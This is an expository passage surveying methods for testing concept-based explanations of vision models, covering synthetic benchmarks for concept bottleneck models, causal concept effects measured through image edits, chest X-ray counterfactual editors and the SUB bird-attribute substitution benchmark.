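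Mikriukov and colleagues took 2,679 boxes containing people from COCO photographs and searched for recurring patterns in the activations of one detector, YOLOv5. They cut out the image regions that caused each pattern. A person then looked at 30 groups of regions and chose three that clearly showed legs, heads and torsos, with 100 patches each. To make a test picture, the program pasted one to five patches of the same kind onto random noise, though it could also use natural scenes as backgrounds. With noise, heads and legs have the same kind of background, so a CAV for "head" can't rely on the sky behind people's heads, although it could still rely on the outline of the patches.

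They fitted each CAV 15 times, then multiplied its F1 score for telling the concept from the other two by the average cosine similarity between the repeated CAVs. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that takes both misses and false alarms into account. In one layer of SSD, another detector, the result was 0.962 × 0.945 = 0.91 when they averaged each channel over all positions before fitting, and 0.891 × 0.580 = 0.52 when they used a separate weight for every position. Averaging leaves far fewer weights to fit and prevents the CAV from depending on where the concept is. Using 80 training pictures per concept was usually only slightly better than using 40 to 60.

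A good score for YOLOv5 is weak evidence that it represents heads particularly well, because the researchers chose the patches from patterns in its activations. The other detectors are a fairer test, and their best layers were about as stable as YOLOv5's.

### Benchmarks for concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then derives the class from them. If the model wrongly reports streaks in a skin lesion, a doctor could correct the error and get a new diagnosis. Training and testing such a model requires a label for every concept in every image. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels are partly wrong or missing. When a CBM does badly on such a collection, it is hard to tell whether the model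 or the labels are at fault.

Their alternative is a program that draws robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two main variants, some with subtypes, which makes 7,680 different robots possible. The experimenters chose a rule that determines how likely a robot is to be a Glorp, given its parts.

In one experiment, the rule depended on whether the feet were pointy or flat. Only six of the ten foot shapes appeared in the training pictures. An ordinary network without named concepts was 88 percent accurate. A CBM with the right list of concepts started at 84.5 percent and reached 92.0 percent after the experimenters corrected all its concepts. They gave a second CBM the list that human annotators might have written, with the six foot shapes as separate concepts. It reached only 85.7 percent after every correction. For the 40 percent of test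 robots with unfamiliar feet, the correct value for all six foot concepts was "absent", which gave the model no information about whether the feet were pointy. Its accuracy was 77 percent on these robots and 92 percent on the others.

A more elaborate design, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, also did no better than the ordinary network. Its activations did contain the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet told pointy from flat with 99 percent accuracy. But probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A tester who fitted the first probe would conclude that the network encodes pointy feet, even though the part of the network that predicts the class had no chance to learn this encoding.

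Skirzyński and colleagues also had CLIP label the concepts. The resulting CBM was 71.9 percent accurate on its own and 53.6 percent accurate after the experimenters replaced all its predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy fell because a CBM predicts concepts as probabilities, such as 0.63, and the exact value can carry other information about the image. When the experimenters rounded the model's own predictions to 0 or 1, accuracy dropped by a similar amount, although rounding did not change which concepts the model judged to be present. Because of this problem, called leakage, a unit labelled "pointy feet" can help predict the class for reasons unrelated to feet.

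Average accuracy over many concepts can hide a failure on the one that matters. The concept detectors were no better than chance at recognising whether a robot had knees, so this concept needed correcting most often. A simulated expert and a language model both gave the right answer for about 80 percent of the concepts. Corrections from the expert achieved 42 percent of the possible gain, but those from the language model achieved only 11 percent, because it couldn't recognise knees either.

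Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, used a related benchmark to test linear probes on 12 pretrained networks. Their program takes patterns from a set of 16 abstract designs with invented names and places them on a tiled background. Each of the three classes has two rules, such as "Alorn or Vornex, and Krad or Zandool, and none of four others". Class predictions were more than 94 percent accurate with two versions of the network ConvNeXt V2, but the probes for the patterns averaged 93.3 percent with one version and 56.9 percent with the other, where guessing gives 50. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 39.0 percent for the classes and 79.9 percent for the patterns. Class accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether probes can read the concepts, even when the concepts define the classes. Mirhaji and colleagues warn that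 they did not rule out clues in the backgrounds, which might let a network predict the class without the patterns.

### Labels that a program can compute

The second benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues consists of pictures of completed Sudoku boards, and the task is to check whether a board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, such as "row 5 contains every digit exactly once". A program computes these labels from the digits before it draws the board. A single wrong concept is enough to make the model reject a valid board. If each detector is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

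1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

The predicted share of boards with at least one wrong concept is 24 percent for ε = 0.01 and 56 percent for ε = 0.03. The experiment showed the same pattern. As the pictures became blurrier, each detector lost only a few points of accuracy, but this share rose from a quarter to more than half.

A program can also label as many chess positions as the tester likes, computing from the placement of the pieces whether a king is in check or which side has more pieces. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues studied the chess knowledge of AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself. Pahde and colleagues mention this work as one use of concept vectors. Because chess positions are AlphaZero's normal input, the results apply to the network doing the task it was built for. For a vaguer concept, such as king safety, a programmer has to choose a formula, and the test can be no better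 than that formula. This approach rarely works for photographs, because nobody can write a simple program that computes from the pixels whether an animal has stripes.

### From artificial images to a deployed network

The main weakness of these tests is that many of the networks learned their task from the artificial images. An experiment with cartoon birds can show that one kind of CAV is more accurate than another, and one with robots can show that a type of CBM fails when a concept is missing. These results are about methods and architectures, so a hospital can't use them to find out whether its X-ray network encodes a sign of disease.

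Researchers can avoid this by showing artificial images to a network that learned from photographs, as Lovering and Pavlick did with three of their five networks and Mikriukov and colleagues did with their detectors. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) tested CLIP on rendered objects in three shapes and three colours, and found that its representations are compositional, which roughly means that its representations of "red" and "cube" combine into its representation of "red cube". Such results concern a network that people use, but a single object is much easier to recognise than the same object in a crowded street. A failure would also be ambiguous, because a network might recognise stripes on a zebra and miss them in a drawing.

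Making the pictures more realistic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hesse and colleagues tested their artificial birds with photographic backgrounds and textured body parts. The networks learned to ignore these additions and the measurements hardly changed, so the researchers kept the simpler version. This suggests that realism matters little for comparing explanation methods, but the networks had still learned from artificial birds.

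Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to carry over when the real task shares the mechanism behind it, though they warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic. They have some evidence of this for leakage, because correcting the concepts also reduced accuracy on two real datasets. A finding by Mirhaji and colleagues carried over less well. They inferred the class from the detected concepts, the rules and the network's own class prediction. On the drawn patterns, this raised accuracy by 27 to 46 percentage points for three networks that predicted the class poorly, and changed it by at most 0.7 points for the nine that predicted it well. On photographs of bees, it lowered accuracy for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. A tester who had seen only the results on drawn patterns would have had no reason to expect this loss, though some of it may be due to the labels, since every photograph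 of a species was labelled with the same concepts, whether or not the pollen on the bee's legs was visible.

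## Changing one concept and measuring the effect on the output

A program that draws cartoon birds can give any bird a different beak, so researchers can measure how the beak affects a classifier's output. Doing the same with photographs requires changing one concept in a photograph and leaving everything else the same.

Comparing different photographs is much less reliable than editing one. Suppose that in a collection of street scenes, most photographs with a bicycle also show a car. A bicycle classifier will then give higher scores, on average, to photographs with cars, even if it ignores cars, because those photographs are more likely to include bicycles. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue for testing classifiers with edits. If someone removes the cars and the bicycle scores stay the same, the classifier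 does not use cars.

### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for image I, and E is the average over images. The do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the concept by hand: do(C = 1) puts the concept in every image and do(C = 0) removes it, while everything else stays the same. Without the do-operator, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and these usually differ in many other ways.

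Suppose a zebra classifier gives three photographs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 after someone paints over the stripes. The differences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and their average, the causal concept effect (CaCE), is 0.3.

Because CaCE is an average, opposite effects can cancel. If red raises the score for half the images and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the CaCE is 0 even though the classifier uses red. The individual differences are therefore worth examining too.

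### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first tested their measure on pictures of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour, red or green. A program could redraw each bar in the other colour, so the true effect of colour on the classifier was known. They trained several classifiers on datasets in which colour and orientation were linked to different degrees.

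In one dataset, 60 percent of the horizontal bars and 40 percent of the vertical bars were red. Changing the colour had no effect on this classifier's output, so the CaCE was 0.00. But the average score for "horizontal" was 0.21 higher for red bars than for green ones. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would show about the same difference. If the two classes are the same size, 60 percent of the red bars and 40 percent of the green bars are horizontal, so its average scores would be 0.6 and 0.4.

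The TCAV score for this classifier was 0.76. When 99 percent of the horizontal bars and 1 percent of the vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.58 and the TCAV score was 1.00. A TCAV score is a share of images, so it need not equal the true effect, but it should fall to about 0.5 when the concept has no effect, and it didn't. Goyal and colleagues also describe a classifier trained with 90 and 10 percent red bars that still ignored colour, and its TCAV score was 1.0.

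They blame the correlation between colour and class. The vector for "red" may partly represent "horizontal", much as the one in Elements moved towards "triangle". Alternatively, colour may have a consistent effect too small to matter, which TCAV would still count because it considers only the effect's direction. Either way, someone who relied on the score would wrongly conclude that colour is important.

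### Pasted objects and blonde hair

It is hard to change only one concept in a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, on images labeled with their class and the concept. The generator produces a picture from these two labels and a list of random numbers. Two pictures generated with the same class and random numbers, one with the concept and one without, should differ only in the concept. The average difference in the classifier's scores over many such pairs estimates the causal concept effect (CaCE).

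They tested the estimate on two more kinds of image. For the first, they pasted an object cut from a COCO photograph into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position. For the second, they trained classifiers to tell women from men in celebrity photographs, and varied how many of the women and men in the training data were blonde.

| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
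|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (approximate) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (approximate) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

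The estimates are close to the true effects, but the simple difference between averages is always too large. The TCAV scores for rooms and faces are harder to criticise than those for the bars, because the concept had some effect in all the room and face cases and a score above 0.5 is therefore correct.

The researchers chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When two kinds of room were easy to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the pasted object. So a strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it.

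The results for faces are weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair. The figures in that column come from StarGAN, another generator, which is good at changing hair colour. If both generators also changed the make-up, for example, their estimates could agree and both be wrong.

A second version of the method can study single photographs. It starts from a real image, infers the random numbers that would reproduce it, and generates the same image with the concept switched. In a classifier trained mostly on women with glasses and men without, removing the glasses from an image of a woman lowered the score for "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. This version was much less accurate on the bars. When 99 percent of the horizontal bars and half of the vertical bars were red, it estimated an effect of 0.04, while the true effect was 0.39.

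### Two checks on the generator

A generator that learns from photographs of streets may also add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for this and tried them on coloured handwritten digits.

The first test changes the class itself, a concept that must have a large effect. If the generator turns a 3 into a 7, the output of a good digit classifier should change completely. The effect is measured as the average absolute difference over the ten class probabilities. A complete switch lowers one probability from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 2/10, or 0.2. The measured effect was 0.152.

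The second test uses a concept that can't affect the output: a meaningless extra label, assigned to each digit at random with probability one half. The estimated effect of changing this label was 0.003.

There is good reason to distrust a generator that fails either check, but passing both is little evidence that it can change a specific concept without changing others. A generator can draw convincing digits and ignore a random label, yet still change the thickness of the strokes whenever it changes the colour.

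### Four ways to edit

Newer methods differ mainly in how they make the edit, and therefore in the labels they need.

| Kind of edit | What the tester needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | Pixel masks | Put an object into a bathroom |
| Restyle a region | A segmentation model that recognises the concept | Make a road look snowy |
| Switch a label in a generator | Image-level labels to train the generator | Turn brown hair blonde |
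| Give a written instruction | A sentence | Add a lung mass to an X-ray |

Cutting and pasting gives the tester the most control. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used it mainly on pictures of birds against land or water and cars against different scenes. Masks let them replace the background and leave the bird unchanged. They measured the drop in the score of the predicted class, which can reveal an effect even if the predicted class stays the same. They discarded pairs with failed edits or obvious artefacts, and kept only those in which the drop exceeded a threshold. This suits their aim of studying cues that matter, but averaging over the remaining pairs would overstate how much a classifier uses backgrounds in general.

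The main experiment replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the edited picture, one layer at a time. In early layers, this changed the output about as much as editing the picture did, but in late layers it had little effect because information about the cue had spread to other positions. A late layer's activation map can therefore have high values over a wheel even though changing the activations there would barely affect the class score.

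### Croquet without grass

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used two existing segmentation models, one for 182 concepts and one for 1,230, instead of drawing masks. Another program then changed the texture of the segmented region and left the rest of the photograph unchanged. It used 14 styles, such as "snow", "wooden" and "graffiti", with three example images of each.

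Changing the texture of the grass lowered a VGG16 classifier's accuracy by 25 percent on photographs of croquet balls but didn't affect it on photographs of collies. The result for collies is a useful control because it shows that strangely textured grass doesn't always lower accuracy. The classifier also depended on dresses to recognise grooms and on people to recognise tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with.

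But restyling doesn't remove a concept. Snowy grass still has the outline of a lawn, and the result depends on the style. Making plants "floral" reduced accuracy on damselflies by 15 percent more than making them "snowy" did. These figures therefore measure how sensitive the classifier is to a particular change in the grass, which is not quite the CaCE of "grass".

Santurkar and colleagues developed the edits to test a way of repairing classifiers. They changed the weights of one layer so that it would treat a wooden wheel, for example, like an ordinary one. With three pairs of pictures from a single class, this also corrected errors in other classes, often more than 20 percent of them. Retraining on the same pictures usually caused more errors in other classes than it fixed. The layer may therefore represent wheels similarly on different vehicles. But the repair worked better when the researchers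 matched the activations over the whole picture, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to wheels.

### Editing by written instruction

Image editors that follow written instructions let a tester change a concept without supplying masks or concept labels. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) also automated the choice of concept. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes what a classifier might rely on, requests edited or newly generated pictures, and examines the classifier's scores. It then predicts which new pictures will score high and which low, and starts again if the predictions are poor.

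To check the method, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known behavior. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score if, say, a bird is not on a beach. GPT-4 compared the program's descriptions with those from three simpler methods and judged the program's closer to the truth in about 60 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no difference.

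They also built ten classifiers that each depended on two attributes. Five required both attributes, such as wooden benches on a beach, and the program found both for four of them. The other five accepted either attribute, and the program found both for only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

The program then found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks. The final checks compared newly generated pictures with and without the attribute, but these pictures can differ in other ways. For example, a picture of a teacher in a classroom may show more children and books than one of a teacher in a park. Comparing a photograph with an edited copy of it would provide better evidence.

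Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, test vision-language models, which answer questions about photographs and can explain their answers. If the explanation for recognising a stop sign is that it has eight sides, an image editor such as FLUX.2 or Gemini Image changes the sign's shape, and the researchers ask the question again. They check each edit automatically, using a segmentation model to outline the object and a program to compare the two pictures. More than 10 percent of the pixels inside the outline must have changed, and fewer than 30 percent of those outside. If a second attempt also fails, they drop the edit.

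The check's results matched those of two human annotators on 90 and 95 percent of 128 edits, even though it allows changes in almost a third of the surroundings. The annotators agreed with each other on 87 percent. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an answer and explanation that both fitted the edited picture in 60 percent of cases.

A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise the car without headlights. Ding and colleagues therefore count an unchanged answer as a failure only if it no longer fits the picture or the explanation still mentions the headlights. For the same reason, a concept with a CaCE of 0 may still matter in images with fewer other clues.

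### Testing X-ray classifiers

Editing images through written instructions may help hospitals get around the shortage of masks. *RoentMod* combines a chest X-ray generator with a general image editor, without further training. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used it to add one finding at a time to X-rays without any recorded findings, then checked whether four existing classifiers also raised their scores for other findings.

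Changing one finding in an image also changed all four classifiers' scores for other findings. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised Ark+'s scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a cue for another.

Two radiologists had examined 800 edited X-rays beforehand. They considered 93 percent realistic, and six of the eight findings appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images that were supposed to show them. But the editor also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 percent of the images for most other findings, and in 92 percent of those for edema (fluid in the lungs). A classifier that raises its score for "enlarged heart" after such an edit may be right. Real patients with edema often have an enlarged heart too, but changing both at once keeps a tester from measuring the effect of edema alone. The enlarged hearts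 don't as easily explain why adding edema also changed the scores for hernia.

The experiment compares real X-rays with edited ones, so some of the change in scores could come from passing the image through the editor. Cooke and colleagues warn that edits may contain changes that people can't see. A hospital could check for this by giving the editor a healthy X-ray, asking it for a healthy chest, and measuring how much the scores change.

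*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that depends less on perfect edits. Patients too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken lying down, which gives a different view of the chest, so a classifier may use the view as a cue for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers trained ten classifiers on data in which the view and effusion were linked to different degrees, then edited the view and counted how often their predictions of effusion changed.

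This happened in 11 percent of cases for the classifier trained without a link and in 47 percent for the one trained with the strongest link. All ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real X-rays, so the AUC would not have exposed the problem. Some of the 11 percent may come from flaws in the edits, but flawed edits alone can't easily explain why the same kind of edit gave very different results for different classifiers. A hospital could use this design to compare two classifiers even if its image editor isn't perfect.

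### Unintended changes

Xing and colleagues also measured the side effects of several image editors by using each to add or remove an effusion in 1,000 X-rays. Separate classifiers evaluated the results, so some of the apparent errors may come from the classifiers.

| Editor | Input besides the X-ray | Effusion changed as requested | View unchanged | Patient's sex unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
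| SDXL | Text | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| RadEdit | Text and a mask | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| RadEdit, adapted to use concept labels | Labels | 68.2% | 100.0% | 97.6% |

The editor given only a text prompt made the requested change most often, but it also appeared to change the patient's sex in almost a third of the images. Masks prevented most of these side effects but made the edit fail more often. The version with labels usually made the change with few side effects, but it had to be trained on labeled X-rays. So the kind of edit that takes the least preparation is also the least suitable for isolating a concept, at least with these editors.

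Another option is to paste the original pixels back wherever the edit shouldn't have changed anything. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) trained an editor that also learns which region to change. In areas that should have stayed the same, pasting reduced the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. Of 2,400 requested edits, 97.4 percent made the right change, and 93.5 percent also left other findings alone and had acceptable quality. Pasting can't help if the editor picks the wrong region or if the unwanted change is inside the right one.

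Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can produce a picture unlike anything in the network's training data. If removing a zebra's stripes lowers the zebra score, the score may have fallen because the classifier wasn't trained on plain white zebras. Changing something irrelevant by a similar amount, such as the texture of the sky, would show how much of the drop occurs because the picture is unusual.

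### Concepts that cannot vary alone

CaCE assumes that a tester can change one concept and keep all the others fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail for concepts that exclude each other. For example, a bar can't become vertical and stay horizontal. For concepts with several values, such as the colour of a digit, they compare one value with another instead of comparing the concept's presence with its absence.

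Many concepts are loosely linked. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers of faces, where making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. An edit that makes a brown-haired person older could keep the hair brown or let it turn grey. Keeping it brown tests whether the classifier responds to other signs of age, such as wrinkles. Letting it turn grey estimates how the classifier's output would change for an older person, including any effect of grey hair. Both tests are legitimate, but they can give different numbers, so a tester has to decide in advance which other concepts may change.

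Some newer methods build links between concepts into the edit. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) uses a vision-language model to list everything else that should change with the edited concept. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that lets users switch concepts on and off while accounting for correlations between them. This makes the pictures more plausible, but it can bring back the problem the edits were meant to solve. If the editor adds a car to every picture with a bicycle because the two usually appear together, the tester can't tell which of them the classifier uses.

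Bjøru and colleagues instead write the links down as a causal model, so that others can see and dispute them. They also replace the average effect with the probability that adding the concept would change the classifier's answer, calculated over images that lack the concept and that the classifier does not assign to the class. If the tester knows only part of how the concepts influence each other, the calculation can give a range instead of a single probability.

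## Swapping one attribute to test concept predictors

Editing a picture can also test whether a network recognises a concept, whether or not the concept affects the predicted class. This matters most for concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict the class from named concepts. A CBM for birds might have outputs called "blue crown" and "yellow crown". Its explanations are useful only if these outputs respond to crowns.

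Concept predictors may respond to a bird's species instead of the attribute they are meant to detect. Most research on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, but CBM researchers usually reduce these to 112 concepts and replace the individual labels with a majority vote for each species, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Every photograph of a blue jay is then labelled "blue crown", even if the bird's head is hidden. A model that recognises blue jays can therefore score 100 percent on their concepts without using the crown in any photograph.

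This makes very high concept accuracy a little suspicious. Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels for individual photographs match the species labels only about 82 percent of the time. A model that predicted only what each photograph shows should therefore score about 82 percent, yet CBMs often reach 95 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, since only one person labelled each photograph, but much of it comes from hidden body parts and differences between birds of the same species.

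### Hiding the part

The simplest check is to remove the part a concept describes. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. A CBM trained on CUB still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and "all-purpose" in shape. Its confidence in two of these three predictions stayed high even when the whole head was missing.

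A single photograph is weak evidence, so Heidemann and colleagues also rendered scenes with six kinds of shape and controlled which shapes occurred together. In one dataset, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together or not at all. On new scenes where the two were independent, the network was 99.5 percent accurate on the torus and 43.1 percent accurate on the icosphere. It had apparently learned one shape and used it to predict both. Using a slightly weaker link between the shapes, they confirmed that an ordinary test set hides the problem because it contains the same correlations as the training data.

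In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the area around one body part in images across CUB and recorded how much the concept predictions, which range from 0 to 1, changed. Hiding the relevant part changed a prediction by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model's prediction for tail colour stayed the same after the tail was hidden. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

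They also tested concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a list of numbers. On CUB, the changes were only 0.035 and 0.034. A tail-colour score that changes so little when the tail disappears can't depend much on the tail, though Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer designs like this one. Saralajew and colleagues got a similar result when they blurred the relevant part, which lowered a CEM's concept score by 0.034. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, so the model did use that area even though its concept scores barely changed.

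Hiding a part has a weakness as a test, because a model can predict the part's color from the species and nothing in the picture contradicts the prediction. A birdwatcher who can't see a blue jay's tail, for example, could still say that it is blue and would usually be right. A blue jay with a yellow crown is a harder test, because the usual answer is visibly wrong.

### Tied diffusion guidance

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated such birds for *SUB*, a test set named for its "substitutions" on CUB. They used the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, which has trouble with unfamiliar combinations. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew one with the usual blue crown.

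FLUX is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and, at each step, predicts how much of the current picture is noise and removes some of it. The researchers' method, tied diffusion guidance, runs two of these processes side by side:

1. The user writes two prompts, such as "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown" and "a photo of a bird with a yellow crown". The second is easy for FLUX because yellow-crowned birds exist.
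2. Both pictures start from the same noise.
3. At each step, FLUX predicts the noise in both pictures, and the program compares the two predictions element by element.
4. Where the predictions are similar, both pictures use their average. Elsewhere, each picture keeps its own prediction.
5. The share of averaged elements falls as the process continues, until the two pictures develop independently. The program then discards the second picture.

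If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two predictions for element i, the rule for the blue jay is

aᵢ ← (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 if |aᵢ − bᵢ| is among the smallest fraction η of all the differences

aᵢ ← aᵢ otherwise

and the rule for the other bird is the same with a and b exchanged. Suppose there are four elements, the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. The program then averages the first two elements and leaves the others alone.

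The fraction η depends on the time t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture):

η = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))ᵏ

η is 1 when t is above t_max and 0 when t is below t_min. For colours and shapes, Bader and colleagues set t_max to 0.9, t_min to 0.2 and k to 10, so the two pictures are identical until t falls to 0.9. η then drops to 0.48 at t = 0.85 and to 0.09 at t = 0.75. This brief link is presumably enough because a diffusion model sets the broad layout and colours early, so the blue jay's picture is already starting to form a yellow crown when the two pictures begin to differ.

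Patterns were the hardest attributes to change, so for pattern swaps the pictures stay identical until t = 0.6. The prompts also name a species that has the pattern, as in "a photo of a Cardinal with a spotted belly like a Brown Thrasher".

### Choosing the pictures

The method often fails, so most of the work went into filtering. To find species that FLUX draws reliably, Bader and colleagues generated 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20. They also needed attributes that a program could check, so they kept the 45 that the vision-language model InternVL-2.5 identified with at least 90 percent accuracy in CUB photographs.

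This gave 33 × 45 = 1,485 pairs of species and attribute, with 500 pictures for each. InternVL answered a multiple-choice question about every picture, such as which colour the crown was. The researchers dropped any pair for which fewer than 50 pictures got the intended answer, which left 831 pairs. For each remaining pair, they kept the 50 pictures for which InternVL gave the intended answer with the most confidence.

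Volunteers then looked at 40 pictures of each attribute and judged whether the attribute was present and whether the bird still resembled its species. The researchers dropped attributes that were clearly present in fewer than 90 percent of these pictures. They also dropped individual pairs with other large changes. The final set has 38,400 pictures, 50 for each of 768 pairs, and covers 33 species and 32 attributes.

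For six of the 33 species, the volunteers recognised the original bird in no more than about half of the edited pictures. Bader and colleagues reply that the rest of the bird doesn't matter as long as the new attribute is visible. That is fair when testing whether a model can detect a yellow crown, but the poor recognition is a problem for the claim that models base their answers on the species. A model should be less likely to answer as if a bird were a blue jay when the bird no longer looks like one.

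SUB's labels are much more accurate than CUB's. For 17 attributes, CUB's species labels agreed with the annotations of individual photographs only 57.5 percent of the time. (This is lower than the 82 percent above, probably because that figure covers all 112 concepts and includes the many cases where both labels are "absent".) For the same attributes in SUB, the volunteers judged 98.9 percent of the labels correct.

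The gap makes SUB look slightly better than it is, because its volunteers only had to confirm an attribute named in the question, and the researchers had already removed the attributes that often failed. In a separate test, people chose from all the options, such as every crown colour, and picked the intended one 94.0 percent of the time.

### What the models reported

The CBM results cover only 17 of SUB's 32 attributes because the usual CBM concepts don't include the rest. Bader and colleagues measured how often a model predicts the new attribute and how often it correctly stops predicting the old one. For the second measure, the table instead shows the share of pictures in which the model still predicts the old attribute.

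| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Accuracy on the same attributes in CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, concept and class parts trained independently | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| CBM, both parts trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| CBM, trained independently with labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| One network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
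| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The first CBM looks nearly perfect on CUB but misses the new attribute in most of SUB's pictures. People score low on CUB but notice the new attribute in most of SUB's pictures. Their CUB score measures how often labels for single photographs agree with the species label, so a low score doesn't mean that they are bad at seeing birds.

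The measure for the old attribute is useless by itself, because a model that always predicts "absent" gets a perfect score. The networks trained on one concept each do almost exactly this, since they hardly ever predict that either the old or the new attribute is present. They can still reach 78.3 percent on CUB, probably because most attributes are absent from most birds.

Bader and colleagues give 50 percent as the chance level for the new attribute and conclude that every concept model did worse than chance. A coin toss would score 50 percent, but it would also report the old attribute, and every other crown colour, half the time. A more realistic guesser that answers "present" once in ten tries would report the new and old attributes in 10 percent of the pictures each. Any model that ignores the picture and guesses "present" at a fixed rate will report both equally often, so it makes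 more sense to compare the two rates with each other than with 50 percent.

On this comparison, the CEM does much better than "below chance" suggests, because it reports the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one. The two CBMs trained on species labels do worse than guessing. They report the old attribute more often than the new one, as would be expected if they inferred concepts from the species. The CBM trained on labels for each photograph reports the new attribute less often than its counterpart does, but still more often than it reports the old one.

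Bader and colleagues tested CLIP and five related vision-language models by having each choose the best-fitting option from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". The baseline here is random guessing, which would find the new attribute 9.3 percent of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, found it 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18 to 27 percent of the pictures, two to three times as often as guessing would. They therefore detect many of the swaps but are also biased towards the species' usual appearance. EVA-CLIP's 46.8 percent is not comparable with the CEM's 45.7 percent, because the CEM predicts each attribute separately and can predict several crown colours at once.

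### Later tests on SUB

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *CBM-Bench* with six kinds of concept model, each trained three times. The models predicted the new attribute in 28 to 34 percent of the pictures and the old one in 39 to 50 percent, although five of the six were 95 or 96 percent accurate on CUB's concepts.

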